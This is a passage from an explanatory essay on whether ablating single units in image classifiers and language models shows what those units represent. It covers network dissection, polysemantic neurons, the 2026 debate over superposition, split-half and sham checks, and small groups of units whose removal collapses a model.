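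The argument about co-activation is fairly strong. Low IoU scores are partly due to the threshold, which in the 2017 study kept only the top 0.5% of a unit's outputs. But this explanation applies mainly to concepts that cover a large area, such as sky. Gale and colleagues did not use IoU, and they still found that almost half of the photographs that most activated their best "bus detector" showed no bus.

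The inference about the 37 airplane units is much weaker. We would expect removing one unit to cause only a small loss in accuracy if many units carry the same information, which is likely among 37 units with the same label. Removing all 37 together could reduce accuracy far more than the individual losses suggest, and only that test would show whether it does.

Redundancy can also keep a single unit from meeting the second condition. Freiesleben asks for a network in which individual units co-activate with human concepts and "removing them destroys the functional role" of those concepts. If ten units detect snow and any one of them is enough, removing one won't destroy that role, although removing all ten might. The objection therefore counts more against claims about one unit than against claims about a small group.

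### Do the 2020 group removals answer the objection?

Removing 20 units from Bau and colleagues' classifier brought ski resort accuracy close to chance, a much larger effect than the 8% average Freiesleben cites. But Bau and colleagues chose those units by how much their removal damaged ski resort accuracy, not by their labels. The test therefore shows that accuracy on this class depends on a small group of units, but not that the units detect snow or that the network needs snow to recognise the class. The labels of the top four units fit a ski resort well, but a ranking by damage can select any unit that separates ski resorts from other places, whatever it responds to.

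A better test would choose units by concept first, then measure the fall in accuracy when they are removed. An experimenter could remove every unit labelled "snow" and compare the fall on snowy places with the fall on other places, and with the fall from removing the same number of random units.

Bau and colleagues chose units by label in their image generator, removing those that best matched trees. Freiesleben calls an earlier study of this kind "a strong step in the right direction" because it examined what units do when an experimenter manipulates them. Trees appear in a generator's output, but a classifier outputs only classes, so the role of a concept such as snow is visible only through its effects on them.

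### Harm to the classes that need the concept

A drop in accuracy on one class fits many descriptions of a unit, but the pattern of drops across classes can rule some of them out. The table shows the pattern expected from removing each of three hypothetical units.

| Class | The unit responds to snow | The unit responds to white surfaces | The unit responds to skiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski resort | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
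| Igloo | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Bathroom | No change | Accuracy falls | No change |

An experimenter who measures accuracy only on ski resorts cannot tell the three units apart. Measuring it on igloos and bathrooms as well distinguishes them, provided that other units do not compensate for the one removed.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) ran a large test of this kind in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs, without labels, to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph. Nothing in its training singled out faces or any other category.

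They first showed the network a separate set of pictures that neuroscientists use to locate specialised regions of the brain. They used its responses to identify non-overlapping groups of units that were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. These groups made up 35.7% of the units in one late layer, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. They then trained a simple classifier on the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correct class was among its top five answers for 61.5% of photographs on average.

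Finally, they set one whole group of units to zero across the network's layers and measured the change in accuracy for each class. ImageNet has no class for faces. The classes that lost the most accuracy without the face units included several dog breeds, as well as seat belts and cradles, whose photographs often include people. Removing the scene units mainly affected places and large objects.

For the ten classes that depended most on the face units, removing those units lowered top-five accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues selected the classes and measured the losses on separate images, so selection bias cannot explain the difference. The other groups showed similar patterns. This matters because a loss from one group alone could mean only that some classes are easy to disrupt.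 Neuropsychologists call it a "double dissociation" when damage to one area impairs one ability and damage to another impairs a different one.

The more strongly a class activated a group of units in the intact network, the more accuracy it tended to lose when the group was removed, with an average correlation of −0.57. When Prince and colleagues instead removed the same number of random units from each layer, the correlation was nearly zero and no class lost much more accuracy than the others.

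This is stronger evidence that units with a particular response also have a matching function than the ski resort test provides, because the experimenters chose the units before measuring any damage. However, the evidence concerns large groups of units. Removing only the 1% of units in each layer that were most selective for faces gave a similar correlation, −0.54, but a correlation does not measure how large the losses were. Removing a single unit from one of these groups might have no measurable effect.

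The pattern of damage also shows that the original labels were imprecise. Removing the "face" units reduced accuracy on dog breeds, which suggests that these units also respond to animals' faces, or to some feature that dogs and human faces share. Removing the "word" units impaired recognition of padlocks, wallets and dust jackets, and also of insects. Prince and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the small amount of text in ImageNet, or a connection between letters and other objects made of thin lines. Selective harm can therefore show that a group of units has a distinct function without showing what that function is.

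### Removing the concept from the image

Ablation changes the network and keeps the photograph the same. An experimenter can also leave the network intact, remove the concept from the photograph, and check whether the unit stops activating.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365 by using a generative model to erase the object named by a neuron's label while preserving the rest of the scene. Erasing a volcano reduced one neuron's activation to nearly zero, and erasing a steam train did the same for another. Altering or erasing a barometer reduced a third neuron's activation.

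Overlap alone cannot show that a unit represents a concept. A unit could be active on images of steam trains because it responds to the railway tracks around them, but then it should stay active after the train is edited out. The weakness of this test is the editing, because Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the generative model sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced visible errors elsewhere. If a unit stays active, either its label or the edit could be wrong. The clear cases are also individual examples, so they show how the method works but not how often labels pass.

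Editing the image shows that the concept drives the unit, and ablation shows that the unit affects the answer. Even together, these results do not show that the concept affects the answer *through* the unit, since the unit could affect the answer by responding to something else. An experimenter can test that connection by giving the unit the output it would have had without the snow. Let $s(x)$ be the network's score for "ski resort" on photograph $x$, let $x'$ be the same photograph without snow, and let $s(x;v)$ be the score on the original photograph when the experimenter fixes unit $u$ at $v$. The share of the snow's effect that passes through the unit is

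$$\frac{s(x)-s(x;a_u(x'))}{s(x)-s(x')}$$

where $a_u(x')$ is the unit's output on the edited photograph. In an invented example, the score is 0.80 on the original photograph and 0.30 without snow. It is 0.70 when the photograph still has snow but the unit takes its value from the snowless version, and 0.55 when the unit is at zero. Snow's total effect is 0.50, of which 0.10, or 20%, passes through the unit. Setting the unit to zero lowers the score by 0.25, so more than half of that fall has nothing to do with snow. It comes from the unit's response to other things, or from disruption caused by the zero.

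Singh and Krishna used a similar design in their radar experiment and found that the speckle-selective units were not responsible for the damage that speckle caused.

### Units with several meanings

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. Oikarinen and Weng found that unit 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 activates strongly for snow and skiing, and more weakly for dogs and similar animals. A method that uses only the strongest activations would label the unit "snow" and miss the dogs. If removing the unit lowered accuracy on a dog breed, an experimenter who trusted the label might conclude that the network recognises that breed by the snow in its photographs.

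How much this matters depends on how much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng found that in the first layer, the 10% of images that activated a unit most accounted for only 12.4% of its effect. In the last group of layers, they accounted for 39.4%. That is about four times their share, but about 60% of the effect still came from the other images.

They also measured how much of a unit's effect its label could reproduce. For each image, they used a separate model to estimate how likely the labelled concept was to be present, converted this into a predicted output for the unit, and put the prediction in place of the unit's real output. The score compares the resulting errors with those from fixing the unit at its mean:

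$$\alpha=1-\frac{\sum|L_{\text{predicted}}-L|}{\sum|L_{\text{mean}}-L|}$$

Here $L$ is the intact network's loss on an image, and the other two are the losses with the predicted and mean outputs. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a label no more useful than the mean scores 0. In the last group of layers of ResNet-50, labels from network dissection scored 0.017 on average. Oikarinen and Weng's own method, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, scored 0.073. For unit 136, the largest weights in the sum are for snowmobiles, skis and sleds.

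These scores are the most direct evidence that a unit's label can explain very little of its importance. They probably understate how good the labels are, because the separate model can misjudge whether a concept is present, and because how strongly a unit responds depends on more than the concept's presence. But such errors would have to be very large to account for a score so close to zero.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose assigning concepts to ranges of a unit's activation instead of to the whole unit. They studied language models that sorted texts into classes, such as news topics. For each unit, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its outputs on texts of the target class. They set the unit to zero only when its output fell between $\mu-2.5\sigma$ and $\mu+2.5\sigma$, a range that covers almost all of its outputs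 for that class.

| Model and texts | Units treated | Loss on target class, whole unit | Loss on target class, range only | Loss on other classes, whole unit | Loss on other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 50% | 81.0 points | 78.2 points | 15.4 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-2, news topics | 50% | 87.1 points | 84.9 points | 15.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | 30% | 99.2 points | 98.6 points | 91.2 points | 66.3 points |

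Removing only the range harmed the target class nearly as much as removing whole units, and usually harmed the other classes less. But for one of the four news topics, GPT-2 lost 8.0 points on the other topics from removing ranges and only 2.4 from removing whole units. Haider and colleagues also found units whose outputs for different classes overlapped completely, so no choice of range could separate them. Because they altered 30% to 50% of a layer's units at once, the results do not show how cleanly one unit divides into ranges.

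The same idea could make single-unit ablation more informative. An experimenter could set unit 136 to zero only when its activation is high and measure the drop in accuracy on skiing classes, then set it to zero only when its activation is low and measure the drop on dog breeds. If each range affected only its matching classes, the unit would have two separate roles, and its ordinary accuracy gain would combine the two.

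### The 2026 case for units with one main job

The theory of superposition led many researchers to see polysemantic units as unavoidable. It holds that a network with more concepts to represent than units will pack unrelated concepts into the same unit. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the main evidence for this.

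A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, it responds to a single feature that has no common name, and its two apparent meanings come from the names people tried to give it.

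Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design and to weak tools. After design changes that help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that they would combine unrelated concepts.

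Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents these figures as preliminary and dependent on how many weak activations a researcher includes and what counts as "one thing". That flexibility is a serious limitation because a broad enough description can unite almost any two responses. For example, unit 136 may have two jobs, or it may have one job that centres on sled dogs.

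*Media Monitor* also reports doubts from two other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes.

Two studies from November 2026 tested related claims by examining what neurons do as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in a Llama model was active on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the Gospels. In both cases it promoted the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on what activated the neuron did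 not mention John. An experimenter who looked only at the neuron's inputs would see two meanings and miss the single output they share.

However, the 1% figure counts only cases in which a neuron contributes two concepts *at the same time*. A neuron could contribute snow on one input and dogs on another without adding to this count, and removing it would still affect both.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, addressed this by grouping the ways each neuron in another Qwen model interacted with the rest of the network. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that was far more influential than the others. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Cammarata co-authored the study, so it is not fully independent of the essay.

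This appears to conflict with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that most of a unit's effect comes from its weaker activations. However, the two results come from different networks and different measures. Oikarinen and Weng added up the absolute size of every change, so thousands of tiny improvements and declines counted in full. Such changes largely cancel in an average loss. Weak activations can therefore alter many individual scores slightly without contributing much to performance.

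The result also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that each of 23 language models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, compared with 7.8% in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it still had to keep about twenty times as many as the smallest.

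### What follows for single-unit ablation

If most units do have one main function, a large fall in accuracy is easier to interpret. An experimenter would seldom have to attribute the loss to several unrelated concepts, and the affected classes should have something in common. Zhou and colleagues' waterfall unit fits this, since removing it reduced accuracy most for waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

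Even if removing a unit lowers accuracy on a concept, the unit may detect something other than what its label names. If a unit responds to V shapes and network dissection labels it "car", removing it could lower accuracy on both cars and cats. The loss on cats would look like evidence that the unit also represents cats, when in fact the label is wrong. It would be safer to list the classes that lose accuracy and look for what they share before trusting the label.

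Small effects would still be hard to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A unit can therefore have a clear meaning even if removing it barely changes accuracy.

The 2026 evidence is also weakest for the networks behind the best-known ablation results. Most of it comes from language models, and the evidence from image classifiers depends largely on an improved InceptionV1. The original InceptionV1 is about as old as VGG-16, and researchers found its last layer almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata argues that even there, the messiest neurons had come to cover neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. The same may not be true of the snow unit in Bau and colleagues' VGG-16, so researchers would need to test which classes lose accuracy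 when it is removed.

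## Does the measurement work in transformers and language models?

Ablation works the same way in a transformer as in an image classifier, but each unit is a much smaller part of the model. VGG-16 has 512 units in its last convolutional layer, while even a small language model can have 250,000. In a 2026 attempt to measure such units one at a time, the typical effect was smaller than rounding error. But in some transformers, removing a single unit changes a specific answer, and others stop working altogether after the removal of three or four units.

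### From classes to words

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention heads move information between tokens, and its MLP blocks process the information at each token separately. A unit here usually means one hidden element of an MLP block. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* uses "neuron" more broadly, for a single output of any component, so neuron counts from different studies are not always comparable.

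In VGG-16, each layer's output replaces the one before. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, a long list of numbers that all later layers read. If a unit has output $a$ and a list of outgoing weights $w$, it adds $a\,w$ to that sum. After the last layer, the model compares the sum with a stored list of numbers $u_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. Apart from a final rescaling, the unit's direct contribution to the score of token $v$ is

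$$a\,(w\cdot u_v)$$

Removing the unit subtracts this contribution and leaves what earlier layers added. The removal also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may partly compensate, so the total effect can differ from the direct effect.

A model that can output any text has no fixed list of classes on which to measure accuracy. Instead, the experimenter chooses an answer and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give it. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) defines a unit's effect as

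$$\Delta_u=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(y^*\mid x)-\log p(y^*\mid x;\ a_u=0)\big]$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer to prompt $x$. The effect is positive when the unit helps, like the accuracy gain, and it equals the rise in loss. If removing a unit lowers the answer's probability from 60% to 45%, the effect is about 0.29.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a component's measured importance can depend on whether the reasoning or only the final answer is scored. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) tested four such models on grade-school mathematics. The written reasoning usually stated the answer already, so the models only had to copy it, and their loss on the final answer was at most 0.0036. Without the reasoning, the loss was 1.2 to 1.7 higher. A component could therefore matter a great deal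 to the reasoning and have almost no effect on the final answer's probability. When Mishra pruned attention heads by their effect on the final answer, the two smaller models scored 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than when the heads were ranked by their effect on the reasoning.

Cost is another difficulty. Removing 250,000 units one at a time would take almost three days if each run took a second, and larger models have far more. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a common shortcut. One calculation finds how quickly the answer's probability $p$ changes with each unit's output, and the effect of removing a unit is then approximately

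$$a\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}$$

The shortcut assumes that the probability changes linearly as the output goes from $a$ to zero. If the probability is flat near $a$ and falls steeply closer to zero, the shortcut will badly underestimate the effect.

### When single-unit effects are too small to rank

Mishra measured how MLP units in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 250,880 of them, affect the loss on the model's written reasoning. For single units, the median size of the effect was 0.000024. An increase in loss of that size would lower a token's probability from 70% to about 69.998%.

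Mishra tested whether such a small number meant anything by using a sham perturbation, a change about as small as the rounding errors in the model's arithmetic. Like a sham operation in a medical trial, it shows how much the result changes without the real treatment. The sham gave a measurement floor of 0.0001, about four times the median effect, so the typical unit's effect was too small to distinguish from rounding.

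Mishra also split the problems used to score the units into two halves, ranked the units on each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Units removed together | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The ranking of single units was almost entirely noise. The negative correlation for groups of three has no obvious meaning and suggests that the correlations for small groups are imprecise. Rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 units, which is also the size at which the effects rose above the floor.

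The effects of removing single units also did not predict the effect of removing them together. Mishra removed 50 groups of 100 units, one group at a time, and compared each group's effect on the loss with the sum of its units' separate effects. All 50 sums were negative, which implied that the loss would fall, but it rose for 45 of the groups. Mishra concludes that single-unit effects cancel and that researchers should measure groups of at least 100 units, or larger components such as attention heads.

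These numbers are weaker evidence against measuring single units than they appear. Mishra estimated each unit's effect with a gradient shortcut, whose ranking of units had a correlation of only 0.65 with the ranking from real ablation. That was too low to pass Mishra's own test for using the shortcut on single units. The shortcut assumes that the output changes in a straight line as a unit's activation changes, so some of the apparent cancellation could come from that assumption. The results also come from one family of models.

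A few important units can go unnoticed in a median and a correlation over all units. If 100 of the 250,880 units had large effects and ranked at the top in both halves, the median would not change and the correlation could still be close to zero. The results show that the typical unit has no measurable effect on its own, but they don't rule out that some units do.

### Checks that other studies could use

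Both of Mishra's checks would work for an image classifier. In a test with 100 photographs per class, an experimenter could rank a layer's 512 units by accuracy gain on the first 50 and again on the last 50. This requires no extra runs, only a record of which photographs the network got right. If the two rankings disagree, the differences between most units are too small to interpret.

In a sham ablation, the experimenter changes a unit's output by no more than rounding error and counts how many of the network's answers change. This takes only a few more runs. Some photographs are so close to a tie between two classes that even this small change can alter the answer. If the sham changes three answers for a class, a real ablation that also changes three is no evidence that the unit matters.

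The sham measures noise in the calculation, while the split-half test measures how much the result depends on the choice of examples, a problem that also affects image classifiers. An effect could be much larger than rounding error and still disappear on a new set of examples.

A ranking can also be reproducible but wrong. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) ranked units in language models by their average activity. The ranking barely changed with the amount of text used to calculate it, but removing the *lowest*-ranked units ruined the models' predictions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats split-half agreement as a test of stability, not quality. In one model, the connections it identified for judging open-ended answers were stable across halves but did not reproduce the model's behaviour.

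*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measured how strongly 147,456 units in a language model responded to elements of the Python programming language, such as the word "for" when it starts a loop. Wilam generated two sets of prompts with the same basic structures but different surrounding code. The typical similarity between the two sets of responses was 0.986 out of 1, so a unit's response can be easy to measure even in a model with far more units than VGG-16. But a version of the model with random weights, which had learned nothing, still scored 0.71, so some of the agreement comes from the prompts and the model's design.

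Wilam then removed the 5% of units that responded most to each element and measured the loss at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. Across 16 elements, removing these units raised the loss by a median of 0.40 more than removing random sets of the same size. The units evidently mattered as a group, but each group contained more than 7,000 of them.

This kind of claim needs a comparison with removing random sets. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), removing selected parts of a model's internal state lowered its accuracy on grammar, but removing random parts lowered it by nearly the same amount. A few random sets may not be enough. Mishra removed three random early attention heads from a larger model, one at a time. Removing the first lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, removing the second raised it by 1.8, and removing the third lowered it by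 45.4.

### Units that settle a Sudoku move

The clearest large effect of removing one or two units comes from a model that solves Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to fill the puzzle's 81 cells with digits. Each move is a single token that names a cell and a digit from 1 to 9, so there are 729 possible moves. The model filled 98.4% of cells correctly on new puzzles.

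Kniazev and Fijalkow looked for units in the last MLP block that were active when only one digit could still go in a particular cell. For each unit and cell, they compared the unit's average output in that situation with its highest average for any other number of possible digits. A small group of 91 units stood out. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such unit and ten had two.

They then took 1,000 new positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit. The model was about to fill one of these cells, and they held that cell's unit or units at their average output. The probability of the correct move fell by 0.59, and its score fell by 11.4. The score of the correct move in the other cell rose by only 0.66.

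The probability of that other move must have changed much more than its score did, because probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two moves have equal scores and all other moves have negligible probability, so each of the two has a probability of about 50%. If removing a unit makes the first move's score drop sharply, the second move's probability rises to nearly 100%, although its score has not changed. To test whether a unit affects only one answer, an experimenter should therefore compare scores as well as probabilities.

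The ablation result also does not show that these units identify the correct digit. In 98.8% of cases where a cell had only one possible digit, that digit already had the highest score of the nine before the last MLP block. The unit then raised the scores of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount, which made the model choose that cell. So the unit represents something like "this cell is ready to fill", even though removing it can lower the probability of writing, say, a 7 there.

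The evidence for this is unusually good because Kniazev and Fijalkow chose the units by what they responded to, predicted which move each would affect, and used a second cell in the same position as a control. But they studied only one small model that performs a single task.

### Groups of units for particular tasks

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, looked for task-specific units in two models that take both images and text. They used the same 12,000 photographs for all four tasks: answering questions, reading text, writing captions and choosing a matching caption. Units therefore could not appear task-specific only because the tasks used different kinds of images.

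For each task, they identified the attention heads that mattered most, then ranked MLP units by how much of each unit's direct contribution to the correct answer disappeared when they disrupted those heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the top 1% of units for answering questions lowered performance by 27.3%, compared with 0.85% for random units. They ranked the units on different photographs from those in the test, so the difference does not come from reusing images.

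The next table shows the percentage fall in LLaVA's performance when only the units that were in the top 1% for a single task were removed. A negative number means performance improved.

| Units removed | Answering questions | Reading text | Writing captions | Matching captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question units | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Text units | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Caption units | 0.5 | −2.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
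| Matching units | 0.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| Random 1% of all units | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Removing each of the four groups harmed its own task most, and by more than removing the random units did, although the random set was at least as large as any of the groups. Prince and colleagues found the same pattern of selective harm for faces and scenes in an image network.

Units shared between tasks were sometimes more important for a task than units specific to it. Removing the units that LLaVA used for both answering questions and matching captions lowered its performance on questions by 10.7%, nearly twice as much as removing the units it used only for questions. Removing a random set of matching size lowered it by only 0.2%.

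These results provide little evidence about individual units, since 1% of LLaVA's MLP units is about 3,500. They do show that a large model can have groups of units specialised for a task even if removing any one of them would have no measurable effect.

### Three or four units that break a model

By contrast, removing some much smaller groups of units harms everything. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes a search for such groups in 21 language models. The experimenters added noise to a short text, ranked units by how much their outputs changed, and removed them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty and is calculated from the loss. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

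The number of units needed ranged from 3 to 45, with no clear relation to model size. Three were enough in the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights, but it took 45 in the 32-billion version. In three of the largest models, accuracy fell to zero on all seven benchmarks.

Removing these units one at a time would not have revealed any of this. The experimenters tested every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B:

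| Units removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1.6 million |

Removing the four units one at a time raises the loss by a total of about 0.09, while removing all four together raises it by 11.4. The units are extremely redundant, since any one of them is enough to prevent the collapse. Still, the smallest single effect is about 0.01, or 100 times Mishra's measurement floor, so single removal would probably have marked these units as unusual without showing how much the model depended on them as a group.

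Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ran a similar search in two models that describe images. LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped producing meaningful text after losing four or five units, depending on where in the MLP blocks they were. The same units caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object in the test images. InstructBLIP collapsed only after losing at least 1,000 units, and as many as 14,400 for pictures of trains. Removing equal numbers of random units had a negligible effect in both models.

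InstructBLIP may not be as robust as this comparison suggests. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's units by the size of their outputs alone, but for InstructBLIP they multiplied output size by a gradient. They also note that their method does not guarantee the smallest possible set, so the counts are only upper limits. InstructBLIP could have four critical units that its ranking placed too low.

Many of the critical units in both studies are also of a different kind from those Mishra measured. They are outputs of an MLP block's final step, and each combines contributions from all the block's hidden units before it enters the running sum. Each LLaVA block has 11,008 hidden units but only 4,096 of these outputs. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because removing five hidden units also caused LLaVA to collapse.

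Setting the units to zero may also cause some of the damage by disrupting the network, especially if the units' outputs are always very large. Fixing the same units at their average output instead would help show how much of the damage comes from this disruption.

### Why the results differ

Model size is only part of the explanation. The Sudoku model has about 28,000 MLP units, one-ninth as many as Mishra's model. That difference is far too small to explain the gap between a 0.59 fall in probability and a typical change in loss of 0.000024. Removing three units was also enough to break a model with 72 billion weights.

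How narrowly the experimenter measures the effect probably matters more. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested each Sudoku unit only in positions where they expected it to be active, while Mishra averaged over all the tokens in the model's reasoning. If removing a unit raised the loss by 0.24 on one token in 10,000 and had no effect on the others, its average effect would be 0.000024, the same as Mishra's median. Overall accuracy hides a large drop in accuracy on a single class in the same way. Narrow tasks may also depend on fewer units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP units give as sparse a description of a model's computations as features from sparse autoencoders do.

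The Sudoku units are also in the last MLP block, so no later block can compensate for their removal, and their contribution goes almost directly into the scores. The effect of removing a unit in an early layer has to pass through many later layers, which can weaken or cancel it. Early units can still matter, since two of the four units whose removal broke LLaVA were in one of its first layers.

The studies also chose their units differently. Kniazev and Fijalkow started with units that had a particular response and made a specific prediction about each. The collapse studies searched for the most damaging units. This can find rare and extreme cases but does not explain what those units do. Mishra's median describes a typical unit, and most units in a large model may be unimportant on their own. To find out whether his model also has a few important ones, a researcher could rank the units separately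 on each half of the data and compare the top 100. Two unrelated lists of 100 out of 250,880 would share about 0.04 units on average, so even five in common would be strong evidence that some single-unit effects are real.
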